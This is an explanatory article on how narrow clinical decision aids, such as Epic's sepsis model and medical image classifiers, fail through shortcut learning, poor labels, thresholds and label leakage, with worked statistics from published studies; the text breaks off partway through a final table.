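# When lack of understanding makes narrow automated decision aids unsafe

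## What a decision aid does and what understanding would add

A decision aid is software that answers one narrow question with a score, flag or recommendation, which a person or organisation then acts on. Hospitals use decision aids to identify patients who may be developing an infection or whose scans may show a tumour. Insurers and public agencies use them to identify claims that look fraudulent or people who may not qualify for a benefit. Most contain a statistical model. Its builders collect past cases with known outcomes, and a training procedure adjusts the model so that its output matches those outcomes as closely as possible.

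These aids have failed in several ways. Some models relied on surface patterns that had little to do with the disease or the fraud. In other cases the model worked as its builders intended, and the failure came from wrong inputs, a badly chosen training target, a software fault, or staff who followed the output without checking it. Lack of understanding seems to explain some of these failures, but blaming it for all of them would sometimes lead to the wrong remedy, since a more capable model does not fix a broken data feed. Sorting the failures requires a clear account of what an aid does and a definition of understanding narrow enough to test.

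### From patient record to alert

Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic record software to hospitals, also supplies a model that warns of sepsis, in which the body's response to a severe infection damages its own organs. Even a few hours' warning is useful because prompt fluids and antibiotics lower the risk of death. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the model's second version in August 2025 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

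Suppose a patient arrives in the emergency department with a fever. As staff work, they record the kinds of data that the model takes as input. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists these inputs, which include age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments, medication and procedures. The model computes a score from 66 features of the record. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) write in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that it computes a new score every 15 minutes.

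A learned function turns the inputs into a score. In this model, the function is a gradient-boosted tree ensemble, a long series of small branching rules that check, for example, whether the heart rate is above a certain value or the white-cell count is below one. The training procedure fitted each rule to the errors left by the earlier ones, choosing the rules that best reproduced the labels, which are the recorded answers for past cases. This model's labels came from a formula that counted a patient as septic once staff had ordered a body-fluid culture and antibiotics and a short score of organ dysfunction had risen by two points or more.

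The score runs from 0 to 100 but is not a probability, so a 40 does not mean a 40% risk. Each health system picks the threshold score that triggers an alert, and Epic recommends 25 for a first evaluation. The alert prompts the clinician to consider treatment, and the software does nothing further. The clinician may examine the patient, order tests, start antibiotics, or dismiss the alert as a false alarm.

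Choosing the threshold is a judgement about harms, though it looks like a technical setting. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. A common threshold is 10%. Surgeons who adopt it accept up to nine needlessly extensive operations for each one that a woman with cancer needed. In general, a threshold of *t* implies that a false flag does *t*/(1−*t*) times as much harm as a true flag does good, which at 10% is one ninth. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% (19 false flags per true one) to 40% (three false flags for every two true ones), and more data on tumours would not settle which of them is right.

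### Measuring the score

Tuttle and colleagues followed 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of them, a prevalence (the share of stays with the condition) of 3.3%. At a threshold of 25, the aid flagged 650 of the 1,049 in time, a sensitivity (the share of true cases flagged) of 62%. Its specificity (the share of non-cases left unflagged) was 87.6%, so it wrongly flagged 12.4% of the nearly 31,000 stays without sepsis, or about 3,800. Its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that are correct, was therefore 14.5%.

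Clinicians feel the PPV, because they see flags and do not yet know outcomes. It follows from the other three quantities by a formula that *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* sets out:

$$\mathrm{PPV}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity}\times\text{prevalence}+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\text{prevalence})}$$

Among 1,000 patients of whom 50 (5%) have a disease, an aid with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% flags 40 of the 50, and also 95 of the 950 healthy patients. Only 40 of its 135 flags are correct, a PPV of about 30%. In a clinic where only 10 patients in 1,000 have the disease, the same aid flags 8 of them and 99 of the other 990, and the PPV drops to about 7%. Aids that look for bleeding in brain scans show the same effect. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence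 for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis, reports that 40–50% of alerts are false in ordinary emergency departments, where few patients have a bleed. The calculation above is also slightly optimistic, because it assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one population to the next, when they often change.

Sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold, but the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the chance that a random true case scores higher than a random non-case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because it depends only on how cases are ranked, it can miss gross errors in the probabilities themselves. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, though women at extreme risk would be told they had almost none. Checking calibration,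 the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, reveals such errors. In a later group of 894 women, ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91, but 23% more of them had cancer than the model's probabilities implied.

External validation means testing a finished model on data from a place or period that its builders did not use. Wong and colleagues did this for Epic's sepsis model at four American health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own past patients. To compare the sites, they found the score cutoff at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

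| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Score that catches 60% | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the best AUROC of the four but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. If a hospital in Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many more cases than it expected.

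Measured accuracy also depends on what counts as one test. The Boston figures are based on one score per hospital stay, the highest. When Tuttle and colleagues instead checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed a given score within eight hours, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and the PPV fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

None of these statistics shows whether an aid is worth using. To judge that, Van Calster and colleagues recommend a measure such as net benefit, which is the share of patients correctly flagged minus *t*/(1−*t*) times the share wrongly flagged. At the 10% threshold, ADNEX had a net benefit of 0.44, compared with 0.43 for giving every woman the extensive operation. That gain is much smaller than one might expect from an AUROC of 0.91.

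### A working sense of "understanding"

A fast heart rate is a sign of sepsis because infection raises the heart rate. A nurse who knows this will give little weight to a fast pulse in a patient who has just climbed the stairs, and will not be reassured by a normal pulse in a patient on beta blockers, which lower the heart rate. Understanding here means using the features that are relevant to the outcome for the right reasons, and recognising cases where those reasons no longer hold.

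A model can score well without the first of these abilities. It may have learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what its builders want it to detect. For example, Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019) reports an analysis by Julia Winkler, a dermatologist at Heidelberg, and colleagues, in which surgical ink marks on the skin raised a classifier's melanoma scores for harmless moles and increased its false positive rate. The second ability matters most under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

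Philosophers would want more than this. They disagree about whether understanding something means grasping logical relations among one's own beliefs or real dependencies in the world (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Understanding*, 2021). They also disagree about whether machines can understand. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes both sides of that debate and offers a deliberately minimal account, on which a system understands a property of its target if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, connects to the target in a stable way and supports reliable prediction. On this account, understanding comes in degrees, and today's networks have it in fragments. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) also favors tiers of understanding over a yes-or-no answer.

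Of Freeborn's requirements, stability bears most on safety. In one clinic's archive, ink around a mole may be a reliable warning sign, since doctors mark the moles that worry them. It stops being reliable once somebody marks moles for another reason.

The safety question can do without an answer to the rest. Whatever goes on inside an aid, a tester can change a feature that ought to matter and see whether the score moves, change one that ought not to matter and see whether it stays put, and feed in an unfamiliar kind of case to see whether the aid gives any warning. Understanding in this behavioural sense is something an aid can fail to show, whether or not it could ever have the philosophers' kind. (Some would go further and say that enough reliability makes the word unnecessary, which is a separate dispute.)

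### The counterfactual test

Accident investigators routinely ask whether an event would have happened without some factor. The research group RVS, which maintains a method based on this question for transport accidents, traces the idea to the philosophers David Hume and David Lewis. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's 2008 *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* sets a standard of proof, under which a factor contributed if the event or its harm would *probably* not have occurred without it, and "probably" means a likelihood above 66%.

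A decision aid's error is a failure of understanding if a competent person would have avoided it, given the data available at the time of the decision and knowledge of why those data relate to the outcome. Errors caused by the ink marks qualify, because a dermatologist knows that a colleague's pen marks are not a symptom.

If that person would have made the same error, the next question is whether the people who built or bought the aid could have used knowledge of the field to prevent it, by choosing other data, another target or another threshold. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports a possible example. One of the researchers who tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model objects that the company defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which the researchers consider imprecise and not what matters to patients. If they are right,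 skill in reading the chart would not have helped, because even a model that reproduced those labels perfectly would only have been predicting billing codes.

If neither understanding in the model nor better choices by builders and buyers would have prevented a failure, the fault lies in the input, software, interface or use. For example, a laboratory feed that files one patient's result under another's name would mislead even an expert physician if the value looked plausible. But if the feed reports a potassium level that nobody could survive, for a patient who is sitting up and eating lunch, a competent person would doubt the number, so the case is a failure of understanding in the model.

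The imagined person in this test may use only the information available at the time. A single false alarm is not in itself a failure, because whoever set the threshold accepted a certain number of them in advance; the test is for errors beyond that number. One event can also require several judgments. The Australian investigators judge the contribution of each link in the chain of causes separately, and the same approach suits a case in which a model reacted to ink and a doctor who could see the ink accepted the score anyway.

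Verdicts of this kind depend on evidence about the cause, which is often thin. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, note that outsiders seldom know exactly why an AI system failed, and that the field has no equivalent of aviation's mandatory reporting. They had experts label the goals, methods and technical causes in 41 incidents as "known" or "potential", and slightly more than half of the labels were "potential". The proportion for causes alone is presumably higher, since a system's goal is nearly always known.

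Explanations for the failures of decision aids rest on three grades of evidence. The strongest explanations are **shown by experiment**, meaning that someone removed the suspected cue or repaired the suspected fault and the error went away. The next strongest are **inferred from data**. For instance, Epic's model performed better at sites with more sepsis that began outside hospital, so Wong and colleagues suggest that it detects such cases better than sepsis that begins in hospital. That is reasonable, but the four sites differ in many ways at once. The weakest explanations are **only asserted**. In *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, Mirugwe (2026) credits the better results of TREWS, a rival sepsis system from Johns Hopkins, largely to the nurses and doctors who helped design it, while granting that the two systems also differ in training data, target, setting and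 institutional support. The claim may well be true, but nobody has varied clinicians' involvement in the design while holding the other factors fixed.

### Audit findings and incidents

The Boston hospitals were running Epic's model as a silent trial, on live data but without showing its output to staff. Clinicians were treating patients without the aid, so nobody was interrupted by its 3,800 false flags or reassured when it missed 399 cases. A poor result of this sort is an audit finding, not yet an incident. It is evidence of a fault and a good reason to hesitate before switching the aid on.

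AI incidents are usually defined by the harm they cause. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm such as injury or a violation of rights. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a hazard. A fault in a model becomes an incident only after several steps that a laboratory audit does not cover: an organisation has to use the aid, someone has to receive its output and act differently because of it, and that action has to leave somebody worse off.

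Even a study of live use may not measure patient outcomes. Wong and colleagues studied real alerts at four health systems. At the chosen thresholds, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that followed within 12 hours. The study documented this burden, but it was not designed to measure outcomes, so the researchers could not say whether any patient died or recovered because of the alerts.

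Audits can also be too reassuring, because they tend to leave out what staff do with the output. Many hospitals let clinicians mute an alert for some hours. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting after each alert, the hour-by-hour AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. They think this is probably because patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early, and muting that alarm also silences the later alert that would have come in time.

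## Image classifiers that learn shortcuts instead of disease

The ink that raised melanoma scores is one of several shortcuts that researchers have found in medical image classifiers. Images are well suited to testing for shortcuts because a tester can often see a suspect cue, cut it out or move it to another picture, and see how the score changes. Nearly all the classifiers that failed such tests were research models, so their failures count as audit findings. The melanoma classifier, however, was a product approved for sale in Europe.

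### Why training rewards any predictive cue

Most of these classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through many layers of learned filters and produce a probability. Training adjusts the filters to reduce a penalty, usually cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The penalty depends only on the probability and the label, so relying on a stamp in the corner of an X-ray reduces it as much as relying on a shadow on the lung, if the stamp predicts the label equally well.

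Suppose a builder pools 100 chest X-rays from each of two hospitals, and 30 of the first hospital's patients have pneumonia but only 2 of the second's. A model that has learned only the overall rate gives every image a 16% probability of pneumonia and has an average penalty (log loss) of 0.44. A model that has learned only to recognise the hospital gives the first hospital's images 30% and the second's 2%. Its penalty is 0.35, about a fifth lower, although it uses no information from the lungs.

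Now let this model flag everyone at the first hospital. It catches 30 of the 32 cases, a sensitivity of 94%, and leaves 98 of the 168 non-cases unflagged, a specificity of 58%. To find its AUROC, draw one case and one non-case at random. The case scores higher if it comes from the first hospital and the non-case from the second. If both come from the same hospital they tie, and a tie counts as half:

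$$\frac{30}{32}\cdot\frac{98}{168}+\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{30}{32}\cdot\frac{70}{168}+\frac{2}{32}\cdot\frac{98}{168}\right)\approx 0.76$$

Within either hospital, every patient has the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5 and a doctor would learn nothing from the score about which patients to treat.

Checking calibration on the pooled data would not expose the problem, since 30% of the patients with a score of 30% do have pneumonia. Kina and Petersen (2026) point out in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* that ordinary training tends to produce this result, because it matches a model's scores to the disease rate in each group the model can recognise.

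Networks also tend to learn the easier cues. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe this as simplicity bias: when a watermark and a complicated shape both predict the label, the network often learns to rely on the watermark. Testing on held-out images from the same pool won't reveal the problem, because those images carry the same watermark.

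### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

Something close to the two-hospital example happened with real data. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. The researchers attribute Mount Sinai's high rate to sicker patients and to a looser labelling rule, which counted a report as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

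A research model trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from both sources combined. Its AUROC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone, 0.733 on the NIH images alone, and 0.815 on images from Indiana. A rule that ranked patients by hospital and ignored the X-ray had an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined images.

To test whether the difference in prevalence was responsible, Zech and colleagues drew five training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Overall prevalence was 5% in every group, and the groups differed only in how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

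| Pneumonia rate in training, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC on new images from both | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model scored on images from the hospitals it was trained on, but none of that gain carried over to Indiana. Whether the model actually got worse in Indiana is harder to tell, because there were only 39 Indiana images with pneumonia and the 95% confidence interval around 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730. In the main study, the model trained on both hospitals did at least as well in Indiana (0.815) as models trained on the NIH alone (0.725) or Mount Sinai alone (0.756), so pooling the data may not have harmed the model, although it did make the model look much better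 than it was.

A separate network could recognise the hospital, identifying NIH images with 99.95% accuracy. It relied heavily on the metal tokens that technicians place in the frame to mark left and right, but it did not need them. When the researchers divided images into 49 regions, about 36 on average were each enough to identify the NIH. Training on images from one hospital would not necessarily have solved the problem. Another network separated Mount Sinai's ward patients from its emergency patients without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were archived with their colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

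A doctor who knows that a third of the X-rays at one hospital show pneumonia is right to start with more suspicion there. But that doctor would not use the hospital to choose between two patients in the same ward, and would drop the assumption after taking a job in Indiana. The model lacked the understanding to recognise when a reason no longer holds. Its builders could also have prevented the error. Equalising prevalence removed nearly all of the performance gap between the training hospitals and Indiana, and reporting the AUROC for each hospital separately would easily have revealed that the overall figure was inflated.

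### COVID-19 models and the source of the image

Early in the pandemic, several research groups trained COVID-19 detectors on data with an even stronger shortcut. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models to see what they had learned. Every positive image came from an online collection of 408 X-rays, taken from journal figures and websites, and every negative from the NIH, so any visible difference between the two collections predicted the label perfectly.

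When DeGrave and colleagues tested their models on X-rays from a region of Spain, the models lost half of their predictive performance. Simpler networks showed the same drop, so excess complexity did not cause it. Patients with mild infections may have normal X-rays, so the researchers also tried counting as positive only those images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the drop remained.

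The researchers then edited the images. In one pair, swapping the left/right markers of a positive and a negative X-ray raised the model's odds of COVID-19 for the negative patient about a millionfold and lowered them for the positive patient by a factor of about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four had a larger effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the frame, where they tended to appear in the collection of positive X-rays, raised the odds about 700-fold.

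No radiologist would diagnose an infection from a letter on the film, so this was a failure of understanding in the model. The builders were just as clearly at fault, since taking all the sick patients from one source and all the healthy ones from another is an elementary error of study design. But more careful sourcing would not have been enough. DeGrave and colleagues also trained models on positive and negative images from the same Spanish region, expecting fewer shortcuts, and those models did badly on outside data too.

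### Chest drains and shortcuts that travel

A drop in performance at a new hospital is a warning sign, but some shortcuts also work at new hospitals and cause no drop. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam as well at new hospitals as at the original ones. If either is related to COVID-19 at both the original and new hospitals, a model can pass external validation partly by relying on it.

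Chest drains are the best-known shortcut. In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, a tube that lets the air out. Many X-rays labeled "pneumothorax" therefore show patients already being treated. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,692 of the 2,665 pneumothorax images in one NIH test set also show a drain.

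Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, whose research model had an AUROC of 0.94 on images with drains and 0.77 on images without. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found the same pattern in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022). They trained models only on CheXpert images and tested them on both CheXpert and NIH images, once with only drained pneumothoraces and once with only undrained ones.

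Such a comparison is inconclusive because patients with chest drains may have larger pneumothoraces, which are easier to see. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* partly addresses this problem by grouping patients by pneumothorax size. It found that CheXNet, a well-known research model, did poorly on patients without drains in every size group, and that its performance improved notably as the share of patients with drains rose.

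These errors affect the patients who most need the aid. Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed, but Zech and colleagues warned in 2018 that a model might use the absence of a drain to clear a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department and has no diagnosis yet. Every hospital uses drains, so testing the model at another hospital might not reveal the fault.

A radiologist knows that a chest drain is a treatment and would keep looking at the lung. The builders could also have addressed the problem by asking what the aid was for. If its purpose is to find pneumothoraces that nobody has noticed, treated patients are poor positive examples. Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020) report in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* that better design can help. Their algorithm first outlines the lungs and then examines the patches most likely to contain a pneumothorax,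 and it performed comparably with and without drains.

### Ink and a marketed melanoma classifier

Julia Winkler's group tested how surgical ink affected the melanoma classifier. For *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), they photographed 130 moles, of which 23 were melanomas, then drew on the skin with a violet surgical marker and photographed the same moles again. They also cropped the marked photographs so that only the mole remained.

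The classifier wrongly flagged 17 of the 107 harmless moles in photographs without ink and 58 in photographs with it, so specificity fell from 84.1% to 45.8%. When the ink was cropped out, it flagged 3. Sensitivity stayed high, as the classifier missed one melanoma in the unmarked photographs and none in the marked or cropped ones. The likely harm from this shortcut is therefore unnecessary surgery.

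Each mole was compared with itself, so the experiment shows directly that ink raised the scores. The researchers suggest this happened because melanomas in the training images had ink around them more often than harmless moles did, but they did not retrain the classifier without the marked images to check. Cropping also removed the surrounding skin, which may be why the classifier did better on the cropped images than on the unmarked ones.

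The model's lack of understanding contributed to these errors, but people also missed chances to prevent them. The manufacturer could have included photos of harmless moles with ink markings in the training data, and a clinic that knew of the problem could photograph moles before marking them.

The same product did much worse in a later test unrelated to ink. Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues (2025), in *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions*, used it on 373 moles at two Australian clinics. It flagged 72 of the 114 melanomas and 120 of the 259 other moles, with an AUROC of about 0.6. The study offers no evidence that another shortcut was to blame. Doctors had already judged all of these moles suspicious enough to remove, and three quarters of the melanomas were at the earliest stage, which probably made the task harder. Poor results at a new site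 can have many causes, and showing that a shortcut is one of them requires testing the cue itself.

### Age, sex and race

Networks can also detect cues that people cannot see. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) trained networks to predict a patient's sex and age from a single X-ray, reaching an AUROC of 0.96 for sex and at least 0.90 for age. Other networks can identify a patient's self-reported race, which radiologists cannot do.

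Such information can be legitimate evidence. Older people are more likely to get pneumonia, for example, and doctors take age into account. It becomes a shortcut when the training data exaggerate the relation, or contain one that does not hold among the patients the model will be used on. Jabbour and colleagues deliberately created this situation by selecting training data in which patients with heart failure were disproportionately 63 or older. On data without this skew, a model trained in the standard way had an AUROC of only 0.66.

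They next trained a whole network to recognise pneumonia from data without the skew, froze all of it except the last layer, and trained that layer to recognise heart failure from the skewed data. The AUROC rose to 0.84, apparently because the last layer had enough freedom to learn the new disease from existing features, but not enough to learn to use age as a substitute.

Evidence from less artificial data is weaker. Trafton reports in *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* that MIT researchers trained models on X-rays from a Boston hospital to detect fluid in the lungs, a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart. The models that best predicted race, sex and age also had the largest differences in accuracy between groups. This would be expected if the models used demographic shortcuts, but it is a correlation across models that usually differ in other ways too.

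The researchers tried two remedies. One penalised a model for poor results in its worst-served group, and the other removed demographic information from its internal features. Both reduced the differences in accuracy between groups at the Boston hospital without much loss of overall performance. When tested on data from five other hospitals, the corrected models remained accurate overall, but large differences between groups reappeared in some of them. Removing demographic information worked slightly better than penalising poor results in the worst-served group. A hospital that buys a "debiased" model therefore cannot assume that the correction will hold for its own patients.

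The result of the counterfactual test is only provisional here. A radiologist who cannot see race in an X-ray could not have taken this shortcut, but nobody has shown how many of the models' errors the shortcut caused. Builders and buyers can still measure accuracy by group at each site, whatever the cause of the errors.

### Information that a model holds but may not use

Researchers often look for shortcuts by training a small classifier, called a probe, on a model's internal features. If the probe can recover the patient's race or the hospital, the features contain that information, but it may not affect the diagnosis. The final layer of a typical network computes a weighted sum of the features. If the features that encode race have zero weight, or their contributions to the sum cancel out, that information does not affect the score, even though a probe can recover it.

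Models can encode a signal without using it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) cites work on clinical models that often encoded age or sex without this always leading to unfair predictions. It also cites a study of synthetic brain scans in which models encoded some signals that they did not use for the main task. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise NIH images, so its high accuracy is even weaker evidence that pneumonia models use the hospital as a shortcut. It shows that the X-rays contain information that identifies the hospital, but only the experiment with varied prevalence shows that pneumonia models use it.

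Testers can close this gap by editing images. If they add ink to a mole and the score goes up, the ink must be responsible, because the mole, the patient and the camera are the same as before. But an edited image may also change the score merely by looking odd, which is why DeGrave's group compared the markers with random patches. Some cues can't be edited this way. Nobody knows which pixels carry a patient's race, so researchers have to manipulate the training data instead, as Jabbour's group did with age.

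### Finding and removing shortcuts

The usual first step in detecting a shortcut is a saliency map, which colours each part of an image by how much it influenced the score. DeGrave's group identified the left/right markers this way. The maps are less useful when the cue is spread thinly across the image or invisible to people.

Achara and colleagues propose OSCAR, a method that replaces inspection with a statistical comparison of three models. One is the model under audit, another learns the same task from balanced data, and the third learns to predict the suspect characteristic, such as sex. OSCAR divides the images into regions and ranks them by their importance to each model. If the audited model's ranking resembles the sex predictor's more closely than the balanced model's ranking can explain, the audited model is probably using sex. In tests on photographs of faces, chest X-rays and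 brain scans, the measure was stable across repeated training runs and changed with the strength of the shortcut in the training data. The evidence is correlational, and an auditor has to suspect a particular characteristic and have labels for it.

Drain labels can be wrong. The NIH images have no official record of drains, and Pedersen and colleagues relied on software labels for patients without a pneumothorax. They examined five images closely and found drains in three that the software had marked as having none.

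The simplest way to remove a shortcut is rebalancing, which repeats the rare combinations in the training data until the cue no longer predicts the label. Adversarial training uses a second network to recover the cue from the model's features, and penalises the model when that network succeeds. Disentanglement divides the features into one part for the disease and another for the cue, and penalises any statistical dependence between them. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared these methods on chest X-rays. They arranged the training data so that the patient's sex matched the label for fluid around the lungs in 95% of images, then tested the models on the ordinary test set and on one with this relation reversed.

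| Training method | AUROC, ordinary test set | AUROC, relation reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Disentanglement by distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| The same, with rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Disentanglement by mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Once the relation reversed, the model with standard training did slightly worse than guessing, while plain rebalancing recovered nearly as much performance as the best methods. The rebalanced model still encoded sex but appeared to make little use of it in diagnosis. A probe could recover sex from its disease features with 67% accuracy, compared with 54% for the model that combined rebalancing with distance correlation, yet the two models diagnosed almost equally well. The gains were generally smaller when the original relation was weaker. Müller and Berens stress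 that they removed one known shortcut at a time, and that a model deprived of one cue may rely on another.

Outside the laboratory, data may be scarce and the shortcut may also be present in the validation images. Delzer and Bender compared correction methods under these conditions. Methods that use explanations of the model's decisions generally did best, and the most consistent one added edited copies of images to the training data to break the link between shortcut and label. Most of the methods required information about which images contained the shortcut. An automatic tool for identifying these images performed poorly when there were few exceptions to the usual pairing of shortcut and label, and there were often too few exceptions to determine which settings worked.

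Kina and Petersen leave the network alone and correct its scores. Write π for the disease rate among training patients in one group, such as those with drains, and π* for a common reference rate. In its ideal form, the correction turns a score *r* into

$$r^{*}=\frac{\frac{\pi^{*}}{\pi}\,r}{\frac{\pi^{*}}{\pi}\,r+\frac{1-\pi^{*}}{1-\pi}\,(1-r)}$$

For the model that recognises only the hospital, with a reference rate of 16%, this adjustment changes both 30% and 2% to 16%. Every patient then has the same score, which is appropriate because the model detects no signs of disease.

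In the main experiment, three quarters of the training patients with a pneumothorax had a chest drain, and three quarters of those without a pneumothorax had none. A standard network had an AUROC of 0.995 on test images from patients who had both a pneumothorax and a drain, or neither. On images from patients who had only one of the two, its AUROC was 0.23, which means that a patient with an untreated pneumothorax usually scored lower than a patient with a drain and no pneumothorax. Correcting the scores brought both figures to 0.73. The network must therefore have learned something about the disease itself, but the drain had outweighed it in the final score.

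The test sets had only 100 images, and the method requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. It also lowers the model's score from 0.995 to 0.73 on cases where the shortcut works, so a hospital that compared the two versions on an archive full of treated patients could easily buy the one that relies on the shortcut.

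## Risk scores that learn from what clinicians already suspect

A chest drain on an X-ray reflects a decision that a doctor has already made, and electronic patient records contain many similar signs. For example, the fact that somebody ordered a blood test is informative whatever the result. A model can therefore predict an illness well by detecting what staff already suspect, but a score that repeats their suspicions is of little use to them.

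### What orders alone reveal

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how well models could predict patient outcomes from administrative data generated by clinicians' decisions. They used 42.9 million hospital admissions, and their fullest models included demographic details, the information available at admission and the charges from the first day. These models had an AUROC of 0.89 for death in hospital, 0.82 for a long stay and 0.71 for readmission within 30 days, close to the results of published models that used the full medical record. A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned any physiology, although the published models were tested on other patients, so the comparison doesn't prove that laboratory results and vital signs add nothing.

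A risk score can look accurate without giving doctors an early warning. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. Doctors order a blood culture for 45 of the 50 before those patients meet the formal definition, and for 95 of the other 950. A rule that only checks for a culture order has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Because the score has only two values, its AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, or 0.90. Its PPV is 45/140, or 32%, which is better than most sepsis aids achieve. But every alert comes after a doctor has already thought of infection. If a tester counts only the scores from before the order, all 1,000 patients have the same score and the AUROC is 0.5.

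Researchers call this label leakage. The inputs contain information that gives away the answer but arrives too late to be of use.

### The first version of Epic's model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. It was a penalised logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score. The penalty discourages large weights. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. The inputs included antibiotics.

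The labels also depended on clinicians. The University of Michigan reports that Epic identified sepsis by billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. This is nearly circular for a model that takes antibiotics as an input. If an antibiotic order can set the time of onset, it strongly predicts the label, and the model can fit the labels well without learning the subtler signs that come earlier.

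Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues at Michigan found an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations, 2,552 of them with sepsis. Their definition of sepsis was closer to the one American health agencies use, and they counted only scores from before onset. At a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 1,709 of those with sepsis, or 67%.

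The researchers also checked whether septic patients had received antibiotics before onset or within three hours after it. Of the patients the model flagged, 183 had not. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* adds that 60% of the patients the model missed did get timely antibiotics. Those figures are enough to reconstruct the rest, approximately:

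| Septic patients | Flagged | Missed | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
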